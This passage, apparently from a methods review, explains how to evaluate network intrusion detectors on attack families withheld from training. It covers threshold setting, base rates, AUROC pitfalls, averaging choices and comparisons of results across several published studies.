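Removing an attack family from the training data is not enough if the evaluator then uses that family to make design choices. Redino and colleagues chose features for both parts of their system by trying combinations and keeping those with the best AUROC on a withheld attack type. They don't mention reserving a separate type for this search. If the same type also contributed to the final results, those results partly reflect the search. They also seem to have set the second part's alarm threshold based on how well it separated the withheld attacks from the known ones, which nobody could do for an attack that has not happened yet.

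The effect can be large even if no setting is really better than the others. Suppose an evaluator tries 100 settings, each of which would detect 50% of the withheld family in the long run, and chance typically moves each measured rate by about ten percentage points. The best of the 100 will score around 75%, and the extra 25 points come entirely from picking the best setting after seeing the results.

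Scaling and feature selection can cause smaller leaks that are easy to overlook, so the evaluator has to repeat both steps for each withheld family, using only the data that remain.

An evaluator can legitimately tune a detector for new attacks by using a second attack family as a stand-in. With port scans reserved for the final test, the evaluator could also withhold botnet traffic from training and choose the settings that detect it best. The evaluator then returns the botnet traffic to the training data, retrains the detector with those settings, and scores it once on port scans. Botnet traffic may be a poor guide to port scans, so it is safer to use each of the five remaining families in turn as the stand-in and choose settings that work well across them. Across all six final tests, this takes 30 extra retrainings for each setting and seed.

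### How many families to withhold, and how many flows each needs

Withholding several attack families at once, as the DARPA evaluations did, leaves the detector with fewer examples of attacks and makes a miss harder to explain. If a detector misses botnet traffic when port scans are also withheld, it might have caught the botnet had it trained on port scans. Withholding several families may still be more realistic, because an organisation may well meet several new kinds of attack after it installs a detector. The clearest reason to withhold two families together is that they are closely related, as DoS and DDoS are.

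We can learn almost nothing about infiltration detection from the two infiltration flows that the classifiers missed in *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection*, because a detector that catches half of all such flows has a one in four chance of missing both. The 157 missed botnet flows are much stronger evidence, but they are not independent trials, because infected machines contact their controller repeatedly in much the same way.

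Zaro excluded infiltration and Heartbleed from his experiments because only 36 and 11 flows remained after cleaning. He kept web attacks, but the test set has only 32 of those flows, so each one changes the detection rate by about three percentage points. Even if the flows were independent, a detector with a true rate of 50% could easily score anywhere from 33% to 67%. He reports the web attack and botnet results but draws no conclusions about either family.

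Merging small classes can produce a usable number of flows, but the detection rate then applies to the merged group, not to each class in it. A detection rate for all web attacks could be high because the detector catches password guessing, even if it misses every SQL injection. If the evaluator merges classes, it is worth publishing the number of detected flows for each original class, though the classes are too small for these counts to give reliable rates.

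### Pairing ordinary and withheld folds

In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided 4,047 recorded sessions of AI agents using software tools into training and test sets in twelve different ways, called folds. In five ordinary folds, every type of attack appeared in both sets, in similar proportions. In each of the other seven, they withheld one attack family from the training set and from the worked examples they gave to detectors based on language models.

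The combination helps an evaluator interpret a poor result:

| Ordinary folds | Withheld folds | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High detection | High detection | The attack resembles known ones, or both share a shortcut |
| High detection | Low detection | The detector can learn the attack but does not recognise it from the others |
| Low detection | Low detection | The features or labels are inadequate, so the test says little about novelty |

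King and colleagues also withheld the benign sessions that came from the same hosts as the withheld attacks. Suppose a family of attacks comes from one server, and the training data include that server's benign sessions but not its attacks. The detector could learn to treat the server's ordinary characteristics as a sign of safety and miss the attacks for that reason, rather than because they are new. Testing on benign sessions from familiar hosts could also make the false-positive rate look too low.

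With this precaution, the withheld folds contain both an unfamiliar attack and unfamiliar hosts, so either could cause a drop in the score. Zaro kept the network the same and drew his benign training and test flows from the same pool, so his design isolates the attack family better but is less like deployment on new machines. An evaluator with enough data could run the withheld folds with and without the matching benign records.

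The averages from the two sets of folds are not directly comparable either. Each ordinary fold contains the families in proportion to their size, so common attacks influence the score most, whereas the average over the seven withheld folds weights every family equally. A detector that did well only on the common attacks could score lower on the withheld folds even if withholding a family made no difference. Comparing the two scores for each family separately avoids this.

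To estimate the uncertainty, King and colleagues redrew their test data 1,000 times and recalculated the scores. They redrew whole groups of related sessions because sessions within a group tend to succeed or fail together. They grouped attacks by the malicious modification or content that produced them, and benign sessions by host. The equivalent for network flows would be to redraw whole campaigns, but this is hard to do with CIC-IDS2017 because most of its attacks ran only once.

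## Setting the alarm threshold and choosing the score

The same scores can produce almost any detection rate for a withheld family, depending on the alarm threshold. Many classifiers flag everything above 0.5 by default, but that cutoff has no fixed relation to the number of false alarms. It makes more sense to decide how many false alarms are acceptable, then use benign traffic to find the threshold that meets that limit.

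### A threshold from benign scores

To get a false-positive rate of 1%, Zaro set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores of his 20,000 benign validation flows, which leaves 200 above it. The same threshold should flag about 400 of the 40,000 benign test flows. In his tests on known attacks, the measured false-positive rates were within 0.1 percentage points of the target. An evaluator has to reset the threshold after each retraining because the new model gives different scores to the same flows.

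The number of validation flows limits how low a false-positive rate the evaluator can target. With 20,000 flows and a 1% target, the detector's true false-positive rate typically differs from the target by about 0.07 percentage points due to chance. With a 0.01% target, only two validation flows lie above the threshold, so one unusual flow can change the threshold substantially.

Some detectors go further and raise an alert only when a score exceeds the highest one in the validation data. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, examined this rule in host detectors that track how processes, files and network connections interact. Suppose there are $N$ benign validation examples, and a benign test example comes from the same kind of activity. Each of the $N+1$ examples is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm on the test example is

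$$\frac{1}{N+1}$$

The amount of validation data the developer happened to collect sets the false-positive rate, which is 0.1% with 999 examples and 0.001% with 99,999. When Moon and colleagues shrank one detector's validation set, the median number of false positives rose from 2 to 464, although the model and its test scores stayed the same.

Tied scores cause a smaller problem. If hundreds of benign flows share one score, no threshold can separate them, so a false-alarm rate of exactly 1% may be impossible. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026), which tests detectors for industrial plants, reports detection at the highest achievable false-alarm rate within the allowed limit.

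### Why the withheld attacks must not set the threshold

The rule against using the withheld family to choose features or settings also applies to the threshold. An evaluator could lower the threshold until the detector caught most of the withheld port scans, but doing this for every attack family would give each its own threshold. A deployed detector needs a threshold before anyone knows which attack is coming. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of data from industrial control systems, warns that a score obtained by tuning on the withheld family may reflect the design of the evaluation more than the quality of the detector.

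The mistake also occurs in published code. Moon and colleagues inspected nine released host detectors and found that four used test labels to make choices. In one of the four, MAGIC, the code sets the alarm threshold using results on the test data, although its paper describes a threshold based on false positives on benign data. In two others, Orthrus and Velox, the code uses test results to choose which saved version of the model to keep.

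Moon and colleagues trained 40 copies of Velox to measure the effect of using the test labels to choose which saved version to evaluate. They scored the copies from 0 to 1 on how many attack campaigns they found at different levels of precision. On one host, the average score was 0.755 when they chose the version with the test labels and 0.423 when they used the last one saved.

### One day of alerts

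A false-positive rate of 1% can produce many false alarms when there is a lot of benign traffic. Suppose a network carries 1,000,000 benign flows and 1,000 flows from an unseen attack in a day. The table compares a detector that catches 10% of the attack flows with one that catches all of them.

| | 10% detection | 100% detection |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Real alerts | 100 | 1,000 |
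| Share of alerts that are real | About 1 in 100 | 1 in 11 |

Even with perfect detection, an analyst gets ten false alerts for every real one. If the false-positive rate rose to the 1.6% that Zaro measured on later benign traffic, there would be 6,000 more false alerts.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument for the field as a whole. The base rate is how common attacks are among everything the detector examines, and the fallacy is to ignore it when interpreting an alert. If $q$ is the share of flows that are attacks, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-positive rate, Bayes' theorem gives the share of alerts that are real:

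$$\text{precision}=\frac{q\,d}{q\,d+(1-q)\,f}$$

When attacks are rare, $q$ is tiny and $1-q$ is almost 1, so even a small $f$ can outweigh everything else.

Axelsson imagined a site with a few dozen computers that records 1,000,000 log entries a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting about ten entries, and treated every ten entries as one event. That makes 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, a detector that catches both intrusions can raise only about one false alarm a day, a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, it raises about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of alarms are real.

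The detection rate matters much less in this example. If it falls from 100% to 70% while the false-positive rate stays at 1 in 100,000, the share of real alarms falls only from 66% to 58%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor. He acknowledged that his numbers were assumptions, and nobody had measured how many false alarms a security analyst would tolerate. In the longer version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, he used studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. These suggested that most people would have stopped trusting a system by the time half its alarms were false.

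An alarm budget is easier to judge in alarms per day than as a percentage. In the 1998 DARPA evaluation, Lippmann and colleagues compared systems at ten false alarms a day and considered a system almost unusable if it produced hundreds. On a network with a million benign flows a day, ten false alarms is a false-positive rate of 0.001%, a thousandth of the 1% rate Zaro used. His 20,000 validation flows would be too few to set a threshold for that rate, because on average only 0.2 of them would exceed it. A plant detector that makes one decision every 30 seconds makes only 2,880 a day. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* calculates that a 1% rate would then produce about 29 false alarms a day.

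### Counting attacks instead of flows

An analyst may not need an alert for every flow. If a port scan produces 1,000 flows and the detector flags 10% of them, it raises 100 alerts about the same attack, when one might have been enough. Software that groups alerts by source could also reduce the 10,000 false alerts to far fewer cases. A detection rate of 10% per flow can therefore be useful, provided the analyst gets to the right alert.

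An attack can still be missed when people can review only a limited number of alerts. Moon and colleagues replayed one detector's recorded scores with a rolling cap of ten alerts. Earlier alerts filled the queue, so the cap discarded both alerts about the real attack. They present this as a counterexample, not a typical result. On another host, a cap of ten kept alerts for both attacks, but a cap of five lost them.

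An evaluator who counts attacks also needs a rule for deciding which alerts match which attacks. *Recording-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal OT Intrusion Detection* (2026) credits each continuous alarm with at most one attack, so one long alarm cannot count as detecting several. More generous rules can badly distort a score. ThreaTrace, another of the host detectors that Moon and colleagues tested, raised 994 alarms on one dataset, but only seven of the processes, files or connections it flagged had an attack label. Its usual scoring method also gives credit for labelled items up to two links away from an alarm and ignores false alarms within two links of an attack, which raised its precision from 0.7% to 94%.

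### How AUROC can be high when detection is low

AUROC avoids the choice of threshold altogether. The name stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. It equals the probability that a random attack flow scores higher than a random benign one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC}=P(s_{\text{attack}}>s_{\text{benign}})+\tfrac12 P(s_{\text{attack}}=s_{\text{benign}})$$

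For example, suppose two attack flows score 0.9 and 0.6, and four benign flows score 0.7, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. The attack has the higher score in seven of the eight possible pairs of an attack and a benign flow, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. A detector that scores flows at random would get 0.5 on average.

When Zaro withheld port scans from XGBoost's training data, the model's AUROC on them was 0.949, but it detected only about 10% of them at a false-positive rate of 1%. An AUROC of 0.949 means that a port scan outscores 94.9% of benign flows on average, but at this false-positive rate it has to outscore 99% of them to trigger an alert. Most of the scans scored higher than most benign flows but lower than the highest-scoring 1%.

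One simple pattern that would produce both numbers is for 10% of the port scans to outscore every benign flow and for the other 90% to outscore 94.3% of them. The AUROC is then

$$0.1\times 1+0.9\times 0.943\approx 0.949$$

To catch the remaining scans, an operator would have to accept a false-positive rate of about 5.7%, or 57,000 false alerts on the day described above.

A detector could in principle have an AUROC of almost 0.99 and still catch no attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. This would happen if every attack scored higher than just under 99% of benign flows. AUROC weights all false-positive rates from 0 to 100% equally, so 99% of that range is above the 1% limit this operator would accept.

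Ranking detectors by AUROC can therefore put the wrong one first. Averaged over the withheld families, XGBoost had a slightly higher AUROC than the random forest, 0.966 against 0.963. But at a 1% false-positive rate, the random forest detected 76.2% of attacks on average and XGBoost only 40.2%. Wilkie and colleagues report an AUROC gain of 0.061 for their method on zero-day attacks, but for the same reason an operator cannot infer from it how many more attacks the method would catch.

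AUROC is still useful for diagnosis. A value near 0.5 on a withheld attack family suggests that the scores contain little information about that family. A value of 0.949 with 10% detection suggests that they contain some information, and that a detector that handled unusual benign traffic better might catch more attacks.

In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) recommend calculating the area under the ROC curve only up to a false-positive rate that people could manage. They reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that more than half used unsuitable performance measures, at least in part.

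Precision is another option, since it accounts for the base rate. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) ranks detectors mainly by average precision, which summarises precision across thresholds, because AUROC can stay high when precision is poor. But precision depends on the mix of traffic in the test set. Zaro's test data had 2,309 port-scan flows and 40,000 benign ones. At 10% detection and a 1% false-positive rate, about 36% of the alerts would be real. With the traffic in the worked day, the same rates would make only about 1% of the alerts real. An evaluator who publishes precision needs to state the assumed share of attacks, or readers may mistake the test set's artificial mix for a real one.

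### Averaging over families or over flows

The 40.2% average for XGBoost gives each of the six withheld families equal weight, which is known as macro-averaging. If every flow counts equally instead, called micro-averaging, the same detector scores 70.0%. The difference comes from the two families of denial-of-service attacks:

| Withheld families | Test flows per run | Average detection, by family | Average detection, by flow |
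|---|---|---|---|
| DoS and DDoS | 10,000 | 99% | 99% |
| The other four | 4,642 | 11% | 8% |
| All six | 14,642 | 40.2% | 70.0% |

DoS and DDoS are two of the six families but make up more than two-thirds of the test flows, even though Zaro capped each family at 5,000. In his cleaned data, they make up about 95% of the six families' flows. If the detection rates stayed the same, weighting them by each family's total in the cleaned data would give an average of about 94%.

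An average over flows estimates the share of attack traffic that the detector flags, which tends to favour attacks that produce many flows. An average over families is more useful for judging how the detector would handle a new kind of attack, because a flood that sends 1,000 times as many flows is still one kind of attack. Its drawback is that a family with 32 test flows counts as much as one with 5,000. Neither average shows that XGBoost caught almost all of the floods and very little else.

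### When a class has only a few flows

A perfect score on a small class can be weak evidence. Suppose a detector catches all 11 flows of a withheld class, the number of Heartbleed flows left in Zaro's cleaned data. The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, 95% interval contains every true detection rate that the result does not rule out at that level of confidence. According to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013), the limits have a simple formula when a test succeeds every time or never. If all $n$ flows are detected, the upper limit is 100% and the lower limit is

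$$0.025^{1/n}$$

For 11 flows this is about 72%. A detector that catches 72% of such flows in the long run would still have about a 2.5% chance of catching 11 out of 11. The lower limit rises slowly as the class grows:

| Flows, all detected | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 3 | 29% |
| 11 | 72% |
| 32 | 89% |
| 221 | 98% |

These limits assume that each flow is an independent trial, which is rarely true of flows from one run of an attack. In the extreme case, where all 11 flows are always detected or missed together, the test amounts to a single trial and the interval runs from 2.5% to 100%. The real uncertainty usually lies between these two cases, and one run of the attack is not enough to determine where.

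An average with a margin of error can also describe the variation between random seeds poorly. The neural network that caught withheld botnet flows in only one of its five runs detected 88.2% of them in that run. Its mean detection rate over the five runs is 17.6%, and the usual 95% interval extends 49 points either side, so its lower end is below zero. Running more seeds would not make up for having only one recorded botnet, because each seed retrains the detector on the same recordings.

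### The minimum to report

A report on unseen attacks should state the target false-positive rate and the rate measured on separate benign flows. It should also give the detection rate for each withheld family, the number of flows used to calculate each rate, and the result from every seed. With these figures, a reader can calculate either average and estimate the daily alerts on another network if its benign traffic is similar. Zaro reports the detection rate and number of flows for each family, and provides the individual results in a public file with 2,800 rows.

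## What detectors score on attack families they never saw

Zaro reports all of these figures, so his results are the easiest to interpret. He compared a random forest of 100 trees, an XGBoost model of 300 trees and two small neural networks. One network, a 1D-CNN, applies the same small filters along the list of features. The other, an FT-Transformer, combines features using attention, a mechanism best known from language models. All four learned only to separate attacks from benign traffic, not to identify the type of attack.

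### Four detectors and six withheld families

When the training data included every attack family, all four models detected at least 99.9% of attack flows at a false-positive rate of 1%. The table shows the detection rates after Zaro withheld one family at a time and retrained the models. Each figure is an average over five runs.

| Withheld family | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
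|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service (DoS) | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Distributed denial of service (DDoS) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Port scan | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Password guessing | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Botnet | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% |
| Web attack | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% |
| **Average of the six** | **76.2%** | **40.2%** | **25.8%** | **22.8%** |

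Training on DoS probably helped every model catch the unseen DDoS attack, but only the tree-based models caught DoS after training on DDoS. This may be because the DDoS family contains only one attack program and the DoS family contains four, so a neural network trained on DDoS alone may learn to recognise a narrower range of floods. But the tree-based models succeeded with the same training data, so it contained enough information to recognise the DoS flows.

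Port scans and password guessing don't resemble floods or much else in the training data. XGBoost and the two networks caught at most 10% of either family. The random forest caught roughly half, possibly because some of its trees rely on features that the other models did not use, but Zaro did not test this.

Some results varied widely between runs, including the forest's on port scans and the FT-Transformer's on botnet traffic. For botnet traffic, the 95% intervals for XGBoost and both networks extend at least 40 percentage points either side of the average. Others hardly changed. The forest's interval for password guessing extends only about two points either side, and XGBoost caught close to 10% of port scans in every run.

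Zaro also repeated the test on his split by time with three of the models. Their averages fell further, to 69.6% for the random forest, 37.2% for XGBoost and 18.2% for the 1D-CNN.

In another experiment on the same recordings, the random forest in *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* flagged none of the 157 withheld botnet flows, whereas Zaro's caught 94% on average. A stricter alarm threshold can't fully explain the difference, because that forest's AUROC on the withheld botnet and infiltration flows was 0.431, which means it tended to rank them as less suspicious than benign traffic. This experiment used different features and training data from Zaro's, and it withheld infiltration as well as botnet traffic. The same type of model can catch or miss the same attack depending on such choices.

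### The same test on a second dataset

Zaro repeated the experiment on a corrected version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, with three models and three runs of each. All three again detected at least 99.9% of known attacks. Their detection rates on withheld families were:

| Withheld family | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoS | 99.9% | 99.3% | 6.0% |
| DDoS | 100.0% | 94.3% | 40.6% |
| Port scan | 44.5% | 17.9% | 11.2% |
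| Password guessing | 100.0% | 100.0% | 7.3% |
| Botnet | 100.0% | 99.9% | 67.0% |
| Web attack | 55.7% | 14.5% | 38.8% |
| **Average of the six** | **83.3%** | **71.0%** | **28.5%** |

The models rank in the same order, and port scans and web attacks are again hard for the tree models to detect. But XGBoost's detection rate for unseen password guessing rose from 4% to 100%, and its average rate rose from 40% to 71%. The 1D-CNN detected less than half of the unseen DDoS traffic, although every model detected all such traffic in the 2017 data. How hard a family is to detect depends on how the attack was recorded and what else is in the training data, so the detection rate for "password guessing" on one dataset is a poor predictor of the rate on another.

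The second dataset is only a partial check on the first, because the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity helped stage both and used many of the same attack tools. Zaro's networks were small and trained for only ten passes through the data, so larger ones might do better. He worked alone, but he published his code, so other researchers can check the findings or extend them to other models.

### Why an earlier study found much higher detection

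Sarhan and colleagues' detectors caught most of the nine attack classes that they withheld from UNSW-NB15. They tested a random forest and a simple neural network with two hidden layers. They also used two sets of features from the same recorded traffic: the dataset's original features, and a set based on NetFlow, a format that routers commonly use to export flow records. The detection rates in the version they published in 2023 are:

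| Withheld class | Network, original features | Forest, original features | Network, NetFlow | Forest, NetFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits | 90% | 94% | 81% | 59% |
| Fuzzers | 20% | 15% | 76% | 51% |
| Generic | 96% | 59% | 100% | 99% |
| Reconnaissance | 92% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| DoS | 93% | 97% | 91% | 94% |
| Analysis | 84% | 81% | 88% | 88% |
| Backdoor | 99% | 100% | 97% | 99% |
| Shellcode | 97% | 91% | 99% | 96% |
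| Worms | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Average of the nine** | **86%** | **81%** | **92%** | **87%** |

A looser alarm threshold does not explain why Sarhan and colleagues' results differ from Zaro's. Sarhan and colleagues did not fix the false-positive rate, but it ranged from 0.06% to 0.60%, below Zaro's 1%. Allowing more false alarms would have raised their detection rates or left them unchanged. The comparison is still imperfect, because the benign traffic in UNSW-NB15 may be easier to separate from attacks than the benign traffic in CIC-IDS2017.

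More likely, many of the classes in UNSW-NB15 closely resemble each other. In Campos's tests on this dataset, a random forest separated attacks from benign traffic almost perfectly, but its balanced accuracy fell to 38.2% when it had to name the type of attack. It mistook many Analysis, DoS and Shellcode flows for Exploits, even though it had trained on all four classes. If a detector can't tell Shellcode from Exploits, removing Shellcode from its training data makes little difference, because the Exploits flows provide much the same information.

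Shortcuts may also have helped, because a single traffic generator produced all of these attacks. Neither study tested the other's dataset, so it is unknown how much of the gap comes from related classes, shortcuts, easier benign traffic or differences between the models.

The same table shows how much detection of unseen attacks depends on the features. With the same attacks and recorded packets, switching to the NetFlow features raised the neural network's detection of Fuzzers from 20% to 76% but lowered the random forest's detection of Exploits from 94% to 59%. In the NetFlow data, Sarhan and colleagues also found that Exploits and Fuzzers, the two hardest classes overall, had features farthest from the training data. This fits their explanation that unfamiliar feature values cause misses, although their distance measure also increases with the size of a class.

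### When a new attack has a relative in training

Wilkie and colleagues withheld two small attack classes from training on LYCOS-IDS2017, the rebuilt version of CIC-IDS2017, and got opposite results. Their ordinary neural network had an AUROC of 0.996 on SQL injection, though its training data still included two other web attacks, password guessing and cross-site scripting. On Heartbleed, the AUROC was only 0.07, so the network rated a typical Heartbleed flow as safer than about 93% of benign flows. Catching 95% of the Heartbleed flows would have meant false alarms on 99.4% of benign traffic. Both classes are too small to give precise rates, but the Heartbleed score is clearly worse than the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

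Industrial control systems, which run equipment such as pipelines and water-treatment plants, have far more regular traffic than office networks, so a detector could perhaps learn the normal pattern and notice new attacks as departures from it. *A False Sense of Security?* (Kus, Wolsing and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea on 274,628 packets from a gas-pipeline control system. About 22% of the packets belonged to attacks, which fell into 35 types across seven categories. The study trained a random forest, a support vector machine (which looks for a wide margin between two groups) and a neural network that processes sequences of packets, withholding each attack category in turn.

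The random forest caught 97.8% of attacks that change the system's parameters, such as the target pressure, when it was trained on them, but only 2.2% when it was not. The neural network's detection of false commands to the pump or valve fell from 90.3% to 6.3% when those attacks were left out of training. Precision changed by less than two percentage points, so precision alone would not have revealed either failure.

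Attacks that misuse function codes, which tell a device what operation to perform, were an exception. The random forest detected all of them without having trained on any. Its training data still included reconnaissance attacks, some of which use function codes that never appear in normal operation. When Kus and colleagues trained the random forest and the neural network on either category alone, both models also detected most attacks in the other.

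The second experiment, which trains a detector on a single attack category, helps explain why detectors catch some withheld attacks. The pipeline data have two categories of false sensor readings, one simple and one more elaborate. The random forest caught 55.8% of the elaborate attacks when trained on all six other categories and 55.0% when trained on the simple ones alone, so the other five categories added almost nothing. Kus and colleagues concluded that the detectors mainly learned patterns specific to known attacks and behaved more like signature systems than anomaly detectors.

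Attacks in the same category do not always resemble one another. The dataset describes three attacks in the simple category as random values for the pressure reading. Two sent impossible readings, such as 0 or a number with 32 digits, but the third mostly stayed within the normal range. When the third was left out of training, all three models missed much of it, even though they had trained on the other two. The attacks that changed parameters mostly came in pairs that altered the same value. Detectors could often recognise one attack in a pair after training on the other, so they scored far better when a single attack was withheld than when the whole category was.

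### Recognition that works in one direction

Training a detector on one attack can help it catch a related attack, even if the reverse isn't true. When Kus and colleagues trained the random forest only on attacks whose pressure readings stayed within normal limits, it also caught many of the attacks with impossible readings. Training it on the impossible readings did not let it catch the attacks within normal limits.

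The packet-rate example shows how this can happen. Suppose benign hosts send at most 200 packets per second, a slow flood sends 500 and a fast flood sends 1,000. A detector sets its threshold halfway between the benign maximum and the attack it trains on. If it trains on the slow flood, the threshold is 350 and it catches both floods. If it trains on the fast flood, the threshold is 600 and it misses the slow one. The slow flood gives the more useful threshold because it is closer to normal traffic.

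In *Detecting Novel Variants of Application Layer (D)DoS Attacks using Supervised Learning*, van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues report the same asymmetry for denial-of-service attacks on web servers. They rebuilt records from CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and added details of each web request, giving 103 features. They trained four kinds of classifier on benign requests and one or more attacks, then tested them on an attack left out of training.

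HOIC and LOIC are two programs that flood a server from several machines. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each request the label of the most similar training examples. On the 2018 data, one trained on HOIC scored an F1 of 0.985 on LOIC, but training on any combination of other attacks, including LOIC, gave an F1 of at most 0.500 on HOIC. The classifier did even worse on web requests from botnets, with a best F1 of 0.460 on the 2017 data and zero on the 2018 data, whatever it was trained on.

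Adding more attacks to the training data did not always help. On the 2017 data, training on Hulk alone was enough to get the best result on both LOIC (0.999) and GoldenEye (0.821). The random forest was among the best classifiers on known attacks but never outperformed the others on new ones. However, van de Bijl and colleagues chose each best combination after seeing how it scored on the new attack. A developer would have to choose without those scores and would probably get worse results.

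A more recent test on the internal network of a car found very little transfer in either direction. *Behavioral Residualization for Unsupervised Intrusion Detection in Automotive CAN Networks* (2026) gives the detection rate for each pair of training and test attacks:

| Trained on | Flooding | Random messages | False engine speed | False gear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding | 1.0% | 23.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
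| Random messages | 1.0% | 98.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| False engine speed | 0.0% | 3.9% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| False gear | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0.1% | 99.8% |

A detector trained on false gear messages caught 19.4% of the random messages, but one trained on random messages caught no false gear messages. This may be because only a minority of random messages happen to resemble false gear messages. We can learn little about new attacks from the flooding results, because even a detector trained on flooding caught only 1% of it. The features or the training method must have been unsuitable for that attack.

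The best type of model also differs between these studies. The random forest did best in Zaro's tests. It also beat XGBoost when Campos trained on the 2017 data and tested on the 2018 data, with a recall of 68.3% against 23.5%. But Sarhan and colleagues' neural network averaged higher than their forest with both sets of features. On the pipeline, the support vector machine beat the forest by at least eight percentage points on the forest's three worst categories.

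### Can altered copies replace withheld families?

Researchers sometimes make artificial "new" attacks by altering known ones, which gives them as many examples as they want. Zaro originally planned a test set of altered and blended attacks, and he included withheld families only to check that the artificial attacks behaved like real new ones. They didn't, and he made the mismatch the subject of his paper.

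Zaro altered each flow by changing up to 42 of its 82 features. Those 42 describe things an attacker can influence, such as the size, number and timing of the packets sent. He did not change the server's replies. After each change, he restored basic consistency, for example by rounding packet counts to whole numbers and keeping each average between its minimum and maximum.

He chose some changes at random and others by following the direction in which a model's score fell fastest. He also altered one feature at a time and kept any change that lowered the score. The changes could at most roughly double a typical feature. The table compares the lowest detection rate from any of these methods with the detection rate for withheld families.

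| Model | Altered known attacks | Withheld families | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7% | 76.2% | 24 |
| XGBoost | 99.7% | 40.2% | 60 |
| 1D-CNN | 90.9% | 25.8% | 65 |
| FT-Transformer | 94.6% | 22.8% | 72 |

The first column averages over flows and the second over families. Averaging over families in both columns changes the differences only slightly, to between 23 and 66 points. On the 2018 data, the differences ranged from 16 to 68 points.

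A weak search for evasive changes could also have inflated the detectors' scores. For the tree-based models, Zaro ruled this out with an exact solver, which either finds an evasive change within the limits or proves that none exists. The solver proved that at least 99.8% of the sampled flows could not evade either model. He had no such proof for the neural networks, so a better attack might lower their scores.

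The packet-rate example helps explain the gap. A flood of 5,000 packets per second is still a flood if its rate is doubled or halved, and no change of that size turns it into a password guesser that sends three packets per second. Larger changes don't solve the problem either, because no single size of change would imitate a new family for every model. When Zaro allowed a typical feature to change about fivefold, detection by the 1D-CNN fell to 18.7%, but the two tree-based models still caught about 99% of the altered flows.

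Scores on altered attacks are only a rough guide to which models will better catch new attack families. The tree-based models beat the neural networks on both tests. But the random forest caught almost twice as many flows from withheld families as XGBoost, though the two tied on altered attacks. The FT-Transformer beat the 1D-CNN on altered attacks but did slightly worse on withheld families. With only four models, a correlation as strong as the one Zaro found would arise by chance about one time in five.

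Blends of two known attacks were no better as a substitute for unseen ones. Zaro mixed the feature values of flows from different families, and the models still detected between 70.6% and 94.8% of the blends. A blend lies between two attacks that the detector trained on, where a new attack may not fall. Zaro did not test samples from generative models, which learn to imitate their training data. These samples also start from known attacks, so a researcher who wants to use them should first compare them with withheld families in the same way.

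Tests with altered attacks are still useful for measuring how easily someone could disguise a known attack. Even for that purpose, Zaro's results are approximate because he changed the features, not the packets. Between 74% and 93% of the altered flows broke an arithmetic relation between features, such as the rule that bytes per second equals total bytes divided by duration. When he repeated the experiment with these relations enforced, detection was still 24 to 70 points higher for altered attacks than for withheld families. But some of the altered flows may still be impossible to produce with any sequence of packets. Some of the features he changed also depend partly on the server's replies, so a real attacker would have less freedom than he assumed. Accounting for this could only raise detection of altered attacks and widen the gap.

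## Comparing with detectors built to flag the unknown

When a supervised detector misses an attack withheld from training, either the flow records lack the evidence or the detector failed to use it. An evaluator can investigate by running detectors designed for unfamiliar traffic on the same flows, at the same false-positive rate. If one of them detects the attack, the records contained the evidence and the miss was avoidable.

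### How an isolation forest and an autoencoder score a flow

An isolation forest measures how easily random cuts separate a flow from the others. If five hosts send 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 packets per second, a random cut between 1 and 100 has a 97% chance of isolating the host at 100, while isolating the host at 3 almost always takes at least three cuts. The algorithm builds each tree by repeatedly picking a random feature and a random cut within that feature's range in the training flows. A new flow follows these cuts to the end of a branch. The shorter its average path across the trees, the more unusual it is.

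This method handles floods poorly. If benign hosts send at most 200 packets per second, no cut on packet rate lies above 200. A flood at 5,000 then falls in the same branch as the busiest benign host and looks no more unusual. Each path also usually checks only a few features, so an attack that is unusual in only two or three features can look ordinary in most trees.

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a flow's features into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild the originals. Zaro's version reduces 82 features to 64 numbers and then to 16, and reverses the process. The score is the difference between the original values $x_j$ and the rebuilt ones $\hat{x}_j$, typically

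$$\text{error}=\frac{1}{82}\sum_{j=1}^{82}\left(x_j-\hat{x}_j\right)^2$$

Sixteen numbers cannot store 82 unrelated values, so the network has to rely on regularities in benign traffic, such as larger packet counts usually meaning more bytes. It reconstructs flows poorly when they break these regularities. But Wilkie and colleagues point out that some attacks have low reconstruction errors, so a detector that catches them will also raise many false alarms.

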